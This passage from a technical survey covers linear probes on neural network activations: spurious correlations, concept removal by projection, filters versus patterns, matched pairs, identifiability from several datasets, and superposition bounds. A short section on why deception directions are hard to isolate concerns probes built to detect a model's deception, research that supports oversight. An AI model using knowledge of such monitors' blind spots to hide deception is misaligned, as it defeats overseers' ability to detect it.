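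A test on held-out examples from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this problem, since the correlation holds there too. Comparing the model with an untrained copy might not reveal it either. Training the model on its main task makes that task's label easier to read from its representations, so a probe that relies on that label can do better on the trained model than on the untrained copy.

Kumar and colleagues instead measure a probe's accuracy on the examples where the two labels disagree. They divide it by the accuracy, on the same examples, of a clean probe trained on data where the main label never varies. Their "spuriousness score" is the distance of this ratio from 1. If the probe is right on 45% of these examples and the clean probe on 90%, the score is 0.5. The scores of their probes rose with $\kappa$. The measure requires labels for the correlated feature, so researchers can use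 it only to check for a correlation they already suspect.

### Removing a concept by projection

Some methods use a probe to remove a concept from a model, for instance so that a classifier of job applications can't rely on gender. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe and deletes the component of every activation along the probe's weights,

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert.$$

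Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe to detect a concept, projects out the directions the probe uses, and repeats both steps until no linear probe can detect the concept. If a probe relies partly on correlated features, the projection damages those features too.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender and one for profession, and the probe for gender weights them equally. Projecting out the probe's direction turns $(g, p)$ into $\big(\tfrac{g-p}{2}, \tfrac{p-g}{2}\big)$. If two people have the same profession value, 1, and gender values of 3 and −3, their profession values after the projection are −1 and 2. A classifier that uses only the profession coordinate gave them the same answer before the projection, but now gives them opposite answers because of their gender.

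The example with 99 companions shows that a projection can destroy the correlated features in the training data without removing the concept. In training, every activation is either all +1 or all −1, so the first projection turns every activation into zero and no probe can detect anything. But the projection only subtracts the average of the 100 coordinates from each of them. On new data with random companions, the first coordinate still has the same sign as the label unless all 100 coordinates are equal, so a new probe could detect the concept almost perfectly.

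Kumar and colleagues prove that if the first probe puts weight on both groups of coordinates, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo this. Each further projection shrinks the activations, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the activations. Their experiments started with main-task classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it should not have affected accuracy. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every value of $\kappa$, and sooner when $\kappa$ was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance for every $\kappa$ above 0.5, and on the Twitter datasets it fell below 60%.

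Stopping the removal early can leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than it did at the start. At the point where accuracy first began to drop on Kumar and colleagues' synthetic data with $\kappa$ = 0.8, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Retraining the classifier after every projection reduced the loss of accuracy, but the loss was still more than 20% when $\kappa$ was above 0.8. These results also undermine amnesic probing, which takes a drop in performance after a concept is removed as evidence that the model was using it. Performance dropped here even though the classifiers had not been using the concept.

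Later methods calculate the projection directly from covariances instead of training a probe. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain that a linear probe can't predict a concept if every coordinate has zero covariance with it, and one projection is enough to do this. But correlated features also covary with the concept. In the companion example, all 100 coordinates have the same covariance with it, so the problem remains. Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, which also preserves the covariance between the activations and the main-task label. SPLICE requires the two labels to have different covariance directions, so it can't separate labels that always agree. They also prove that if the final classifier is retrained without a penalty on its weights, every projection that removes the same directions gives the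 same predictions. Preserving the task covariance can therefore help only if the classifier is frozen or its weights are penalised.

### Probes that never see the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept that is missing from its training data. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, not a generative model, and 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and buildings. For each kind of object, they trained an ordinary logistic probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. Each activation had far more than 100 coordinates, and every probe perfectly separated the training images with the object from those without it.

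They then built a "false-positive" probe for each object. For horses, they ran the ordinary probe on more images without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing horses. They trained the false-positive probe to distinguish these 50 images from other images without horses, so its training images contained no horses. On test images with and without the object, the false-positive probes were 74% accurate on average, and the ordinary probes 81%. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for the same object was 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

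Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily on correlated features, but the way they chose the images could produce similar results without any such features. If an ordinary probe had found exactly the right direction and made mistakes only because of random noise, the images it mistook for horses would be those whose noise happened to point in that direction. A second probe trained on them would find the same direction and detect horses well. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse. The experiment shows that we can't infer what was in a probe's training data from its accuracy, but we need other evidence to tell how much the ordinary probes depend on correlated features.

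Some of this evidence comes from images that show what the probes respond to. The probe for cars seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, and the probe for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three kinds of measure for how closely a probe matches its intended concept. The table gives two measures, hard accuracy and the segmentation score, for several probes, including "segmentation probes", which learn to mark where the object is. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy on images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that comes from inside the object's outline. An activation in ResNet50 has many channels, each with a value at every position in a grid. A probe with one weight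 per channel uses the same weight at all positions, so it has far fewer weights to fit than a probe with separate weights for each position.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Logistic, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
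| Segmentation, one weight per channel | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

The logistic probe did only slightly better than guessing on pictures with new backgrounds. Replacing a background also makes a picture look unnatural, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy. But the segmentation probe lost only about four points on the same pictures, so much of the logistic probe's accuracy probably came from backgrounds. The logistic probes improved with more training images and the difference-of-means probes did not, as we would expect if exceptions barely change an average.

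Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that a probe is more likely to find spurious correlations in high-dimensional data. Consistent with this, the probes with one weight per channel have better hard accuracy than their counterparts. But the improvement is only about two percentage points, and all the probes in the table are still far from reliable on unfamiliar backgrounds.

Their remaining measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the probe's score changes when an image is altered in a way that leaves the object in place, such as flipping it. If $\Delta_i$ is the resulting change in the activation and $v$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the measure is

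$$R = 1 - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{|v\cdot\Delta_i|}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}.$$

The logistic probe's robustness scores ranged from 0.938 to 0.989, depending on the alteration. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions would score even higher, about 0.992, because it would be nearly perpendicular to any given change in the activation. High robustness in an activation with many dimensions is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless the probe also detects the concept.

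Probes on language models raise the same concern. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examines whether directions for properties such as honesty capture stable concepts or context-dependent correlations. Text has no background that researchers can simply replace, so it helps to control correlated features when writing the examples. For *What are They Thinking?*, researchers used a language model to write pairs of examples that followed matching sentence templates, so that sentence structure would be less likely to reveal the label.

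## When can a concept's direction be told apart from correlated directions?

No method can separate a concept's direction from a companion feature's if the two coincide in every example. Otherwise a researcher can separate them with enough labels, but the number needed rises steeply with the correlation. Whether they can be separated also depends on which direction the researcher wants, because the weights that best detect a concept usually differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

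### A companion that is always present

*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an observer who has only seen red objects that are large and large objects that are red. Suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes redness, another encodes size, and the two are equal in every example. Each example then gets the same score from the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(5, -4)$, and from any other pair that adds up to 1. More examples of the same kind would not rule out any of these pairs.

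The direction in which redness moves the activation is just as uncertain. If the activation is $z_{\text{red}}\,a_{\text{red}} + z_{\text{large}}\,a_{\text{large}}$ and $z_{\text{red}}$ always equals $z_{\text{large}}$, the data determine only the sum $a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{large}}$, and any split of it between the two concepts fits equally well.

When many directions fit the data, the training method rather than the data determines which one is returned. Even the choice of optimiser can affect the result. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that Adam, a popular optimiser, produced weights quite different from the max-margin direction that ordinary gradient descent approaches, though both optimisers minimise the same function.

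Real datasets can have the same problem. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true from false statements that were simple and uncontroversial, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They acknowledge that these statements can't distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

### Partial correlation

Exceptions make the concept's weight recoverable in principle. Suppose we fit a numerical label by linear regression, $y = w \cdot h + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $r_i$ be the part of the concept's coordinate in example $i$ that the other coordinates can't predict. Least squares estimates the concept's weight from this part alone,

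$$\hat w_c = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, y_i}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

because the other coordinates could equally well account for the rest. If the concept's coordinate has variance $s^2$ and the others predict a share $R^2$ of it, the denominator is about $n s^2 (1 - R^2)$. The variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_c) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R^2}.$$

If only one other concept is correlated with the target concept, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by about 5, so the researcher needs about 5 times as many labels to keep the same precision. At a correlation of 0.99, both factors are about 50.

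Correlation between coordinates affects a probe's predictions much less than its weights. With two coordinates of variance 1 and correlation 0.99, noise of variance 1, and 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.22 for each weight but only 0.03 for their sum. The coordinates are almost equal in most examples, so the probe's score depends mainly on the sum of the weights. Two probes trained on separate samples could therefore make nearly the same predictions even if a coordinate's weight is positive in one and negative in the other.

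A penalty on large weights reduces this instability but biases the estimated weights. If the true weights are $(1, 0)$ and the correlation is 0.99, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gives about $(0.52, 0.43)$, even with unlimited data. Different samples would give nearly the same wrong weights.

High dimension can create the same overlap in a finite sample, even if the coordinates are independent. The concept's coordinate gives a list of $n$ numbers, one for each example, and the other coordinates give $d - 1$ more lists. If the lists are random, the subspace spanned by these $d - 1$ lists captures, on average, a share $(d-1)/n$ of the squared length of the concept's list. So $R^2$ is about $d/n$, and the variance grows by a factor of about $n/(n-d)$.

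Even independent coordinates correlate by chance in a finite sample, which inflates the variance of a least-squares probe's estimated weights. With 4,096 independent coordinates and 5,000 labeled examples, the variance is multiplied by 5.5, about the same as for a real correlation of 0.9 between two coordinates. This factor falls to 2 with 8,192 examples and 1.1 with 40,960. With no more examples than coordinates, the weights have no unique estimate. Adding labeled examples shrinks these chance correlations toward zero, but it doesn't separate a concept from another that always occurs with it.

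The two effects multiply, so a real correlation of 0.9 in a 4,096-dimensional activation with 8,192 labels raises the variance by a factor of about 10.5.

### Filters and patterns

A regression gives the weights that predict the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls such weights a filter and distinguishes them from a pattern, the direction in which the signal moves the measurements. The paper is about brain recordings, where mistaking a filter for a pattern could lead a surgeon to operate in the wrong place.

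A good filter must respond to the concept and cancel noise, and cancelling noise may require coordinates unrelated to the concept. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$. Within each class, the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so it gives twice as much weight to the second coordinate, which by itself contains no information about the class. When noise pushes the first coordinate up, the second tends to go down, so adding the second removes some of the noise. For normally distributed data, this filter is right 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the first coordinate alone.

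Haufe and colleagues proved that every set of filters has exactly one corresponding set of patterns. For a single filter $w$ with score $s = w \cdot h$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(s)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h, s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations with both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is the slope we would get by regressing that coordinate on the score. In the example,

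$$\Sigma_h\, w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score's variance is also 2.67, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, the direction that separates the means. The same formula recovers the direction of "cat" from the earlier perfect "cat" detector, $(1, -0.75)$.

In a simulation with 64 measurement channels, Haufe and colleagues mixed a weak signal with a stronger distractor that overlapped it in some channels. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared the weights of the fitted filters with the signal's true pattern. The average correlation was 0.44 for an unpenalised filter and 0.76 for the best penalised one. Converting the filters to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the filters had large weights in one corner of the channel grid where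 the signal was absent, and these weights were stable across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test.

The weights of a least-squares probe satisfy $\Sigma_h w = \operatorname{Cov}(h, y)$. When $y$ marks two classes, this covariance is proportional to $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, so the conversion gives a pattern that is, up to scale, the difference of means. The researcher could have computed this without training the probe.

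### Difference of means and whitening

The signal and the distractor in the simulation varied independently. Haufe and colleagues note that neither filters nor patterns can separate sources that are themselves correlated. For a concept with direction $v_c$ and a companion with direction $v_a$, the difference of means is

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \Delta_c\, v_c + \Delta_a\, v_a,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in that feature's average value between the classes. If the companion is equally common in both classes, $\Delta_a$ is zero and the difference of means has exactly the right direction, even if $v_a$ overlaps $v_c$. Otherwise it includes some of the companion's direction.

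Whitening transforms the activations so that every direction has variance 1 within each class. Projecting whitened activations onto the difference of their class means is equivalent to applying the weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ to the original activations, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. These weights are a filter, and they are the best linear detector if both classes are normal with the same covariance. Whitening adds no information about how the concept moves activations, since converting the whitened difference back to the original coordinates gives $\mu_1 - \mu_0$.

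The two methods make different errors, which we can compare using the directions $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "happy". Suppose both concepts take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.1. With unlimited data, the angles from the direction of "cat" are:

| How often the two values agree | Difference of means | Weights after whitening |
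|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0° | 33° |
| 90% | 23° | 16° |
| 100% | 27° | 27° |

When the concepts agree 90% of the time, the whitened probe's tilt away from "happy" partly offsets the companion's influence, so this probe happens to be closer to the target concept's direction. When the concepts always agree, both methods return the sum of the two directions.

Marks and Tegmark recommended the difference of means for the situation in the first row. They argued that if another feature overlaps the truth direction but varies independently of truth, logistic regression will find a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. They tested the difference-of-means probe with whitened weights on its training dataset and without whitening on other datasets. It generalised about as well as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions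 of LLaMA-2, but worse on the 7-billion version. They also changed the activations along each direction, which gives separate evidence about what the model uses.

Later comparisons of the two methods differ on how much the choice matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between the logistic direction and the difference of means averaged 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion on two models, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the two directions almost perpendicular.

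Some of this variation may come from the penalty. As the penalty on a logistic probe grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means, because the fit has less freedom to correct for correlated noise. A cosine near 1 between the two directions could therefore mean that there was little correlated noise to correct for, or that a strong penalty prevented the probe from correcting for it. In either case, the agreement does not rule out a correlated concept that shifts both directions.

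*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses continuum regression, a method with one adjustable parameter, to compare the whole range of directions between the filter and the pattern. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the species, results improved steadily as the direction moved toward the pattern. This supports using the difference of means to specify a concept, though the evidence comes from a single dataset.

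### Matched pairs

A researcher can remove many correlated directions by writing inputs in pairs that differ only in the concept. Everything else about the two inputs, such as topic and length, then contributes equally to both activations and cancels when we subtract one from the other. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a language-model agent builds a direction for a concept such as gender by taking the difference of means over 25 pairs of sentences. Within each pair, the sentences are identical except for the word that carries the concept.

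Pairing also reduces sampling error. In the two-cluster model with 4,096 dimensions, an unpaired difference of means needed about 33,000 labels to come within 10 degrees of the true direction. If the members of each pair share 90% of the variance around their class means, the same precision takes about 3,300 labels, or 1,650 pairs.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), another version of Rajendran and colleagues' work, explains why averaging helps when the pairs aren't perfect. The difference between the activations for a true and a false answer to the same question includes a consistent change in truth and other changes that vary from question to question. These other changes average out over diverse questions.

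The paper concludes that the average is parallel to the vector $a$ for which $a \cdot h$ gives the concept's value. This holds only if the filter and the pattern point in the same direction. In the "cat" example, every matched pair differs by $(1, 0)$, which is the pattern, but the vector that detects a cat is the filter, $(1, -0.75)$. Averaging more pairs gives a better estimate of the pattern, which is useful for moving activations, but doesn't give a better estimate of the filter, which is the best detector.

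Averaging also does not remove anything that changes the same way in every pair. If all 25 gender pairs replace "he" with "she", the result may be a direction for those two words. Using names, nouns and pronouns varies the words while keeping the change in gender the same. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) transforms the difference vectors into another space and scales each one to length 1 before estimating their common direction. A pair with an unusually large difference then counts no more than any other, but an unrelated change shared by all the pairs would remain.

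### Why deception is harder to isolate

Deception depends on what the speaker believes, says and wants the listener to think, so a researcher can't change it without changing something else. For example, telling a model to lie in one prompt and to be honest in another also changes the instruction. Marks and Tegmark treat factual truth, deception and compliance as separate properties. If a user asks for an incorrect answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the statement is false but the model is complying.

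It is difficult to write examples that vary deception without also varying something correlated with it. Suppose a mechanic tells a car's owner that the brakes are either fine or failing, and the owner then tells a buyer one or the other. Let $b = \pm 1$ be what the mechanic says and $s = \pm 1$ what the owner says. The owner is deceptive when $s \ne b$. If we compared only the two cases in which the owner says the brakes are fine, deception would always coincide with bad news from the mechanic. If we use all four combinations equally often, $b$ and $s$ each average zero among both the deceptive and the honest examples, so any linear contribution from either statement cancels in the difference of means.

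The remaining direction might still represent contradiction, since the owner contradicts the mechanic in every deceptive example and in no honest one. We could add owners who misheard the mechanic and so contradict him honestly, but the words describing the misunderstanding could become another clue. We could then add owners who misheard him but deceived the buyer anyway. Each addition removes only a correlation that we thought of. Even a direction that tracks deception by characters in a story might not track deception by the model itself.

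### Data from several environments

Researchers can combine datasets in which a concept and a correlated feature are related differently, instead of holding that feature fixed. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement, so a probe could have learned to detect likely text. When they added "not" to the statements, the correlation became −0.63. If likelihood varies equally in both datasets, combining them in equal numbers lowers the correlation to about 0.1.

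Training on both datasets improved generalisation, mostly to other statements containing "not". Combining "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also helped, even though most of the test datasets had a very different form. This is some evidence that training a probe on opposites does more than help it handle negation.

Rajendran and colleagues proved a general result about when several datasets are enough. In their model, a function $f$ turns a hidden vector $z$ with $d_z$ coordinates into an observed input $x = f(z)$. Each of $n$ concepts has a vector $a_i$, and its value in an input is $a_i \cdot z$. A base dataset has density $p(z)$. To create another dataset $e$, the researcher keeps examples in which a chosen set of concepts $S_e$ seems to have values near $b_{ei}$:

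$$p_e(z) \propto p(z)\prod_{i\in S_e}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_i\cdot z-b_{ei})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

They make five assumptions:

1. The function $f$ is differentiable and never gives two hidden vectors the same input.
2. The concept vectors are linearly independent, and at least one dataset selects on each concept.
3. Errors in judging a concept's value are normal with variance $\sigma^2$.
4. Let $M_{ei} = 1/\sigma^2$ and $B_{ei} = b_{ei}/\sigma^2$ if dataset $e$ selects on concept $i$, and let both be 0 otherwise. The matrix $M$ has rank $n$, and some vector $v$ satisfies $v^\top M = 0$ while every entry of $v^\top B$ is non-zero.
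5. For every two concepts $i$ and $j$, some dataset selects on $i$ but not on $j$.

The theorem is that any two models of this form that produce the same datasets must agree on every concept's value, apart from the order of the concepts, a rescaling and a shift. The fourth assumption requires at least $n + 1$ selected datasets, so the total with the base dataset is at least $n + 2$, whatever the value of $d_z$. For five concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions, seven datasets can be enough, whereas recovering the entire hidden vector through interventions typically takes about 1,000 datasets.

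The case of one concept shows how the proof works. Suppose we select one dataset for redness near $b_1$ and another for redness near $b_2$. When we subtract the logarithms of the two densities, $p(z)$ and the squared terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_1(z)}{p_2(z)} = \frac{b_1-b_2}{\sigma^2}\,(a\cdot z) + \text{constant}.$$

The ratio is the same whether we compute it from $z$ or from $x$, so with unlimited data we could recover redness up to scale and shift from the observed inputs alone. With several concepts, the vector $v$ replaces this subtraction, combining the datasets so that the squared terms cancel and the linear terms remain.

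The theorem holds even if redness and size are strongly correlated in the base data, because $p(z)$ cancels. They can't be perfectly correlated, since the theorem assumes that $p$ is a density on the whole hidden space. The selection must also depend on redness alone. If annotators are more likely to call an object red when it is large, the ratio also depends on size, and the theorem no longer applies.

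The theorem identifies $a \cdot z$, the concept's value, but not the direction in which a change in the concept would move an activation. It also does not establish how many examples each dataset needs. In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight hidden dimensions, Rajendran and colleagues recovered the values with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) gives a finite-sample guarantee for a linear method that matches concepts to a learned representation, but the method relies on other techniques to learn a suitable representation first.

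### Changing the input

If red objects tend to be large, a selection of red objects will tend to be large too. Recolouring each object by coin toss instead makes colour independent of size and of every other property fixed before the toss, including those the researcher never thought of. In the "cat" example, adding or removing cats at random would lower the agreement with "happy" from 90% to 50%, and the difference of means would then be exact.

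The researcher must be able to change the concept without changing anything else. This is easy in computer-generated scenes, where a program can move or recolour an object and re-render the picture, but much harder in natural text. Rajendran and colleagues point out that such perfect interventions are often unavailable and that some properties, such as psychological traits, can't be manipulated at all. They therefore prefer selection, which needs only existing examples.

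Randomisation doesn't remove side effects of the edit itself. If a researcher inserts "not" into randomly chosen sentences, those sentences also become longer, so negation and added length coincide however many sentences the researcher edits. Adding an irrelevant word to the other sentences would equalise the lengths. To check for less obvious side effects, the researcher can change the concept in several ways and see whether the resulting directions agree.

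## What can a linear probe read when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions?

Even if a researcher knows a concept's direction exactly, other concepts with overlapping directions can distort the probe's reading. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. How much harm this overlap does depends mainly on how many concepts are active at once and whether the probe must be right on every input or only on most.

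### Three colours in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. As the inputs became sparser, meaning that fewer concepts were active in each one, the networks began to represent more concepts than they had dimensions, with some interference between the concepts.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea by storing three colours in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees:

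$$a_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \qquad a_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A mixture of colours is the weighted sum of these three vectors, so the colours are represented linearly. But different mixtures can give the same activation. One third of red gives $(1/3, 0)$, and so does full red with two thirds each of green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if no input contains more than two colours. Every activation then lies between two of the three vectors, so we can identify the colours and solve for their amounts using the activation's two coordinates.

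A linear probe can't follow this procedure. To read the amount of red, it would have to respond with 1 to the red vector and 0 to the other two. The three vectors add up to zero, so any linear probe's responses to them also add up to zero. If the response to red is 1, the responses to green and blue must total −1. The red direction itself splits this evenly, with −1/2 for each. It reads half red plus full green as 0, although no other permitted mixture has the same activation. The correct formula is

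$$z_{\text{red}} = \max\!\left(0,\; h_1 + |h_2|/\sqrt3\right),$$

which isn't linear. The colours therefore have linear representation without linear accessibility.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses storing two concepts in one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, so that $h = z_1 - z_2$. If the concepts are independent and rarely active, a decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU) recovers $z_1$ almost perfectly, failing only when both concepts are active. If they have equal variance, the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of $z_1$ unexplained, however rare the concepts are, because it also responds to $z_2$.

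### How many dimensions linear probes need

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions $d$ a model needs to store $m$ concepts if at most $k$ of them are active in any input. The concept values lie between −1 and 1. For concept $i$, with vector $a_i$ and probe $b_i$, the reading is

$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The product $b_i \cdot a_j$ is the interference of concept $j$ with the probe for concept $i$. In the colour example, green has an interference of −1/2 with the red direction. The probes succeed if every reading is within $\epsilon$ of the true value on every permitted input.

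Without the restriction to linear probes, a number of dimensions on the order of

$$k\log\frac mk$$

is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse vector from few measurements. The decoder considers all the concept values that could have produced the activation and picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Linear probes for all $m$ concepts need at least on the order of

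$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac mk$$

dimensions, and Garg and colleagues proved that $k^2\log m$ is enough, again up to a constant. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with $d$ in both cases. But ten times as many active concepts require roughly ten times as many dimensions with nonlinear decoding and, ignoring logarithms, a hundred times as many with linear probes.

The proof that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough uses concept vectors with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, and each vector also serves as the probe for its concept. By the earlier bound on random directions, if $d$ exceeds $4\ln m/\mu^2$, some choice of these vectors keeps the inner product of any two different vectors below $\mu$ in absolute value. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ keeps the total interference from $k$ active concepts within $\epsilon$, even if every term has the same sign, and requires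 $d$ to be about $4k^2\ln m/\epsilon^2$.

The proof of the lower bound uses the $m \times m$ matrix of all the products $b_i \cdot a_j$, which has rank at most $d$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own concept. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix with such a diagonal can't have low rank if all its other entries are small. So if $d$ is too small, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ concepts contains a pair whose interference exceeds $\epsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that some probe has interference this large from at least $2k$ concepts. At least $k$ of these interferences have the same sign. On an input where exactly those $k$ concepts are active, the interferences add up to more than $\epsilon$, so the probe fails.

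Garg and colleagues state the same lower bound for probes that only have to detect whether a concept is present, provided $k < \sqrt m$. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe therefore doesn't change how fast $d$ must grow. This is consistent with the example of two concepts in one dimension, because the ReLU decoder there fails whenever both concepts are active, and the theorem applies to such inputs however rare they are.

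### Overlapping vectors without interference

Low interference requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' vectors, but those vectors may be far from perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues show how extreme this can be. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $p$ and $q$, and set

$$a_i = c_i + 3p, \qquad b_i = c_i + 3q.$$

Each probe still responds with about 1 to its own concept and about 0 to the others, even though any two concept vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 and each concept's vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with its probe. So an accurate probe can be nearly perpendicular to the direction in which its concept moves the activation. Garg and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if all the vectors and probes have lengths close to 1. In the example, their lengths are about 3.2.

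### 920 dimensions or 20,000

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear decoding needs about $100 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 920$ dimensions, and linear probes need about $(100^2/\ln 100)\ln 10{,}000 = 20{,}000$. They point out that a typical width of 4,096 is well above the requirement for nonlinear decoding but far below the one for linear probes.

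These numbers show how the formulas grow, but they aren't requirements, because the calculation drops the constants. The theorem about concept values doesn't strictly cover this case, because one of its conditions would require $\epsilon$ above 2.2, which is more than the largest possible concept value.

For yes/no probes, keeping track of the constants in the proof gives a numerical lower bound. An $n \times n$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of size at most $\eta$ has rank at least $n/(1 + (n-1)\eta^2)$. In the example, $n = 10^6/401 \approx 2{,}494$ and $\eta$ is about 1/100, so linear probes need at least about 2,000 dimensions. The random construction gives an upper bound, but with $\epsilon = 1/2$ it needs 2.2 million dimensions, more than twice as many as giving each concept its own axis. The proofs therefore don't settle whether 4,096 dimensions are enough.

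The lower bound also applies to probes for all the concepts together. A model could reserve one dimension for a single concept, and a probe for that concept would then have no interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the two most important concepts had their own perpendicular dimensions when the inputs weren't sparse. If large models also favour important concepts, superposition may affect the concepts researchers probe most often less than the rest.

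### Typical inputs

A probe that fails on some carefully chosen input may still work on almost all others. Suppose the million concepts lie along random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, each of the 100 active concepts has the value 1, and we read each concept along its own vector. One active concept interferes with the reading of another with a standard deviation of 1/64. The interferences have random signs and partly cancel, so the total from 100 concepts has a standard deviation of 10/64, or about 0.16. The concept being read adds 1 if it is present.

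With a threshold of 0.5, the probe raises a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs without the concept and misses the concept in about 0.07% of inputs with it. Its AUROC is above 0.9999. But with 100 of a million concepts active at a time, the average concept is present in only 1 of 10,000 inputs. Among 10 million inputs, the probe would detect nearly all of the 1,000 that contain the concept but also raise about 6,900 false alarms, so only about 13% of its alarms would be correct.

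Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes nearly all the false alarms, so more than 99% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the probe then misses about a tenth of the true cases.

More labels wouldn't remove the interference. A probe could cancel the second concept in the example with "cat" and "happy", but it can't cancel a million concepts with 4,096 weights. The activations here vary almost equally in every direction, so the concept's own vector is already close to the best linear probe.

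More dimensions do help, as long as the number of concepts stays the same:

| Dimension $d$ | Standard deviation of interference | False-positive rate at threshold 0.5 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.21 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 13% |
| 8,192 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 97% |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved similar results for the harder task of reading every concept correctly at once. They treat each concept as present or absent and read it with a threshold along its own vector. If concepts are active at random and independently, their guarantees allow on the order of $d/\log m$ active concepts. With random concept vectors, the readings can be correct on every input only if at most about $\sqrt{d/\log m}$ concepts are active. Typical inputs with $k$ active concepts require on the order of $k \log m$ dimensions, which is close to what nonlinear decoding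 needs. For yes/no questions, linear probes are therefore at a disadvantage mostly on unusual inputs.

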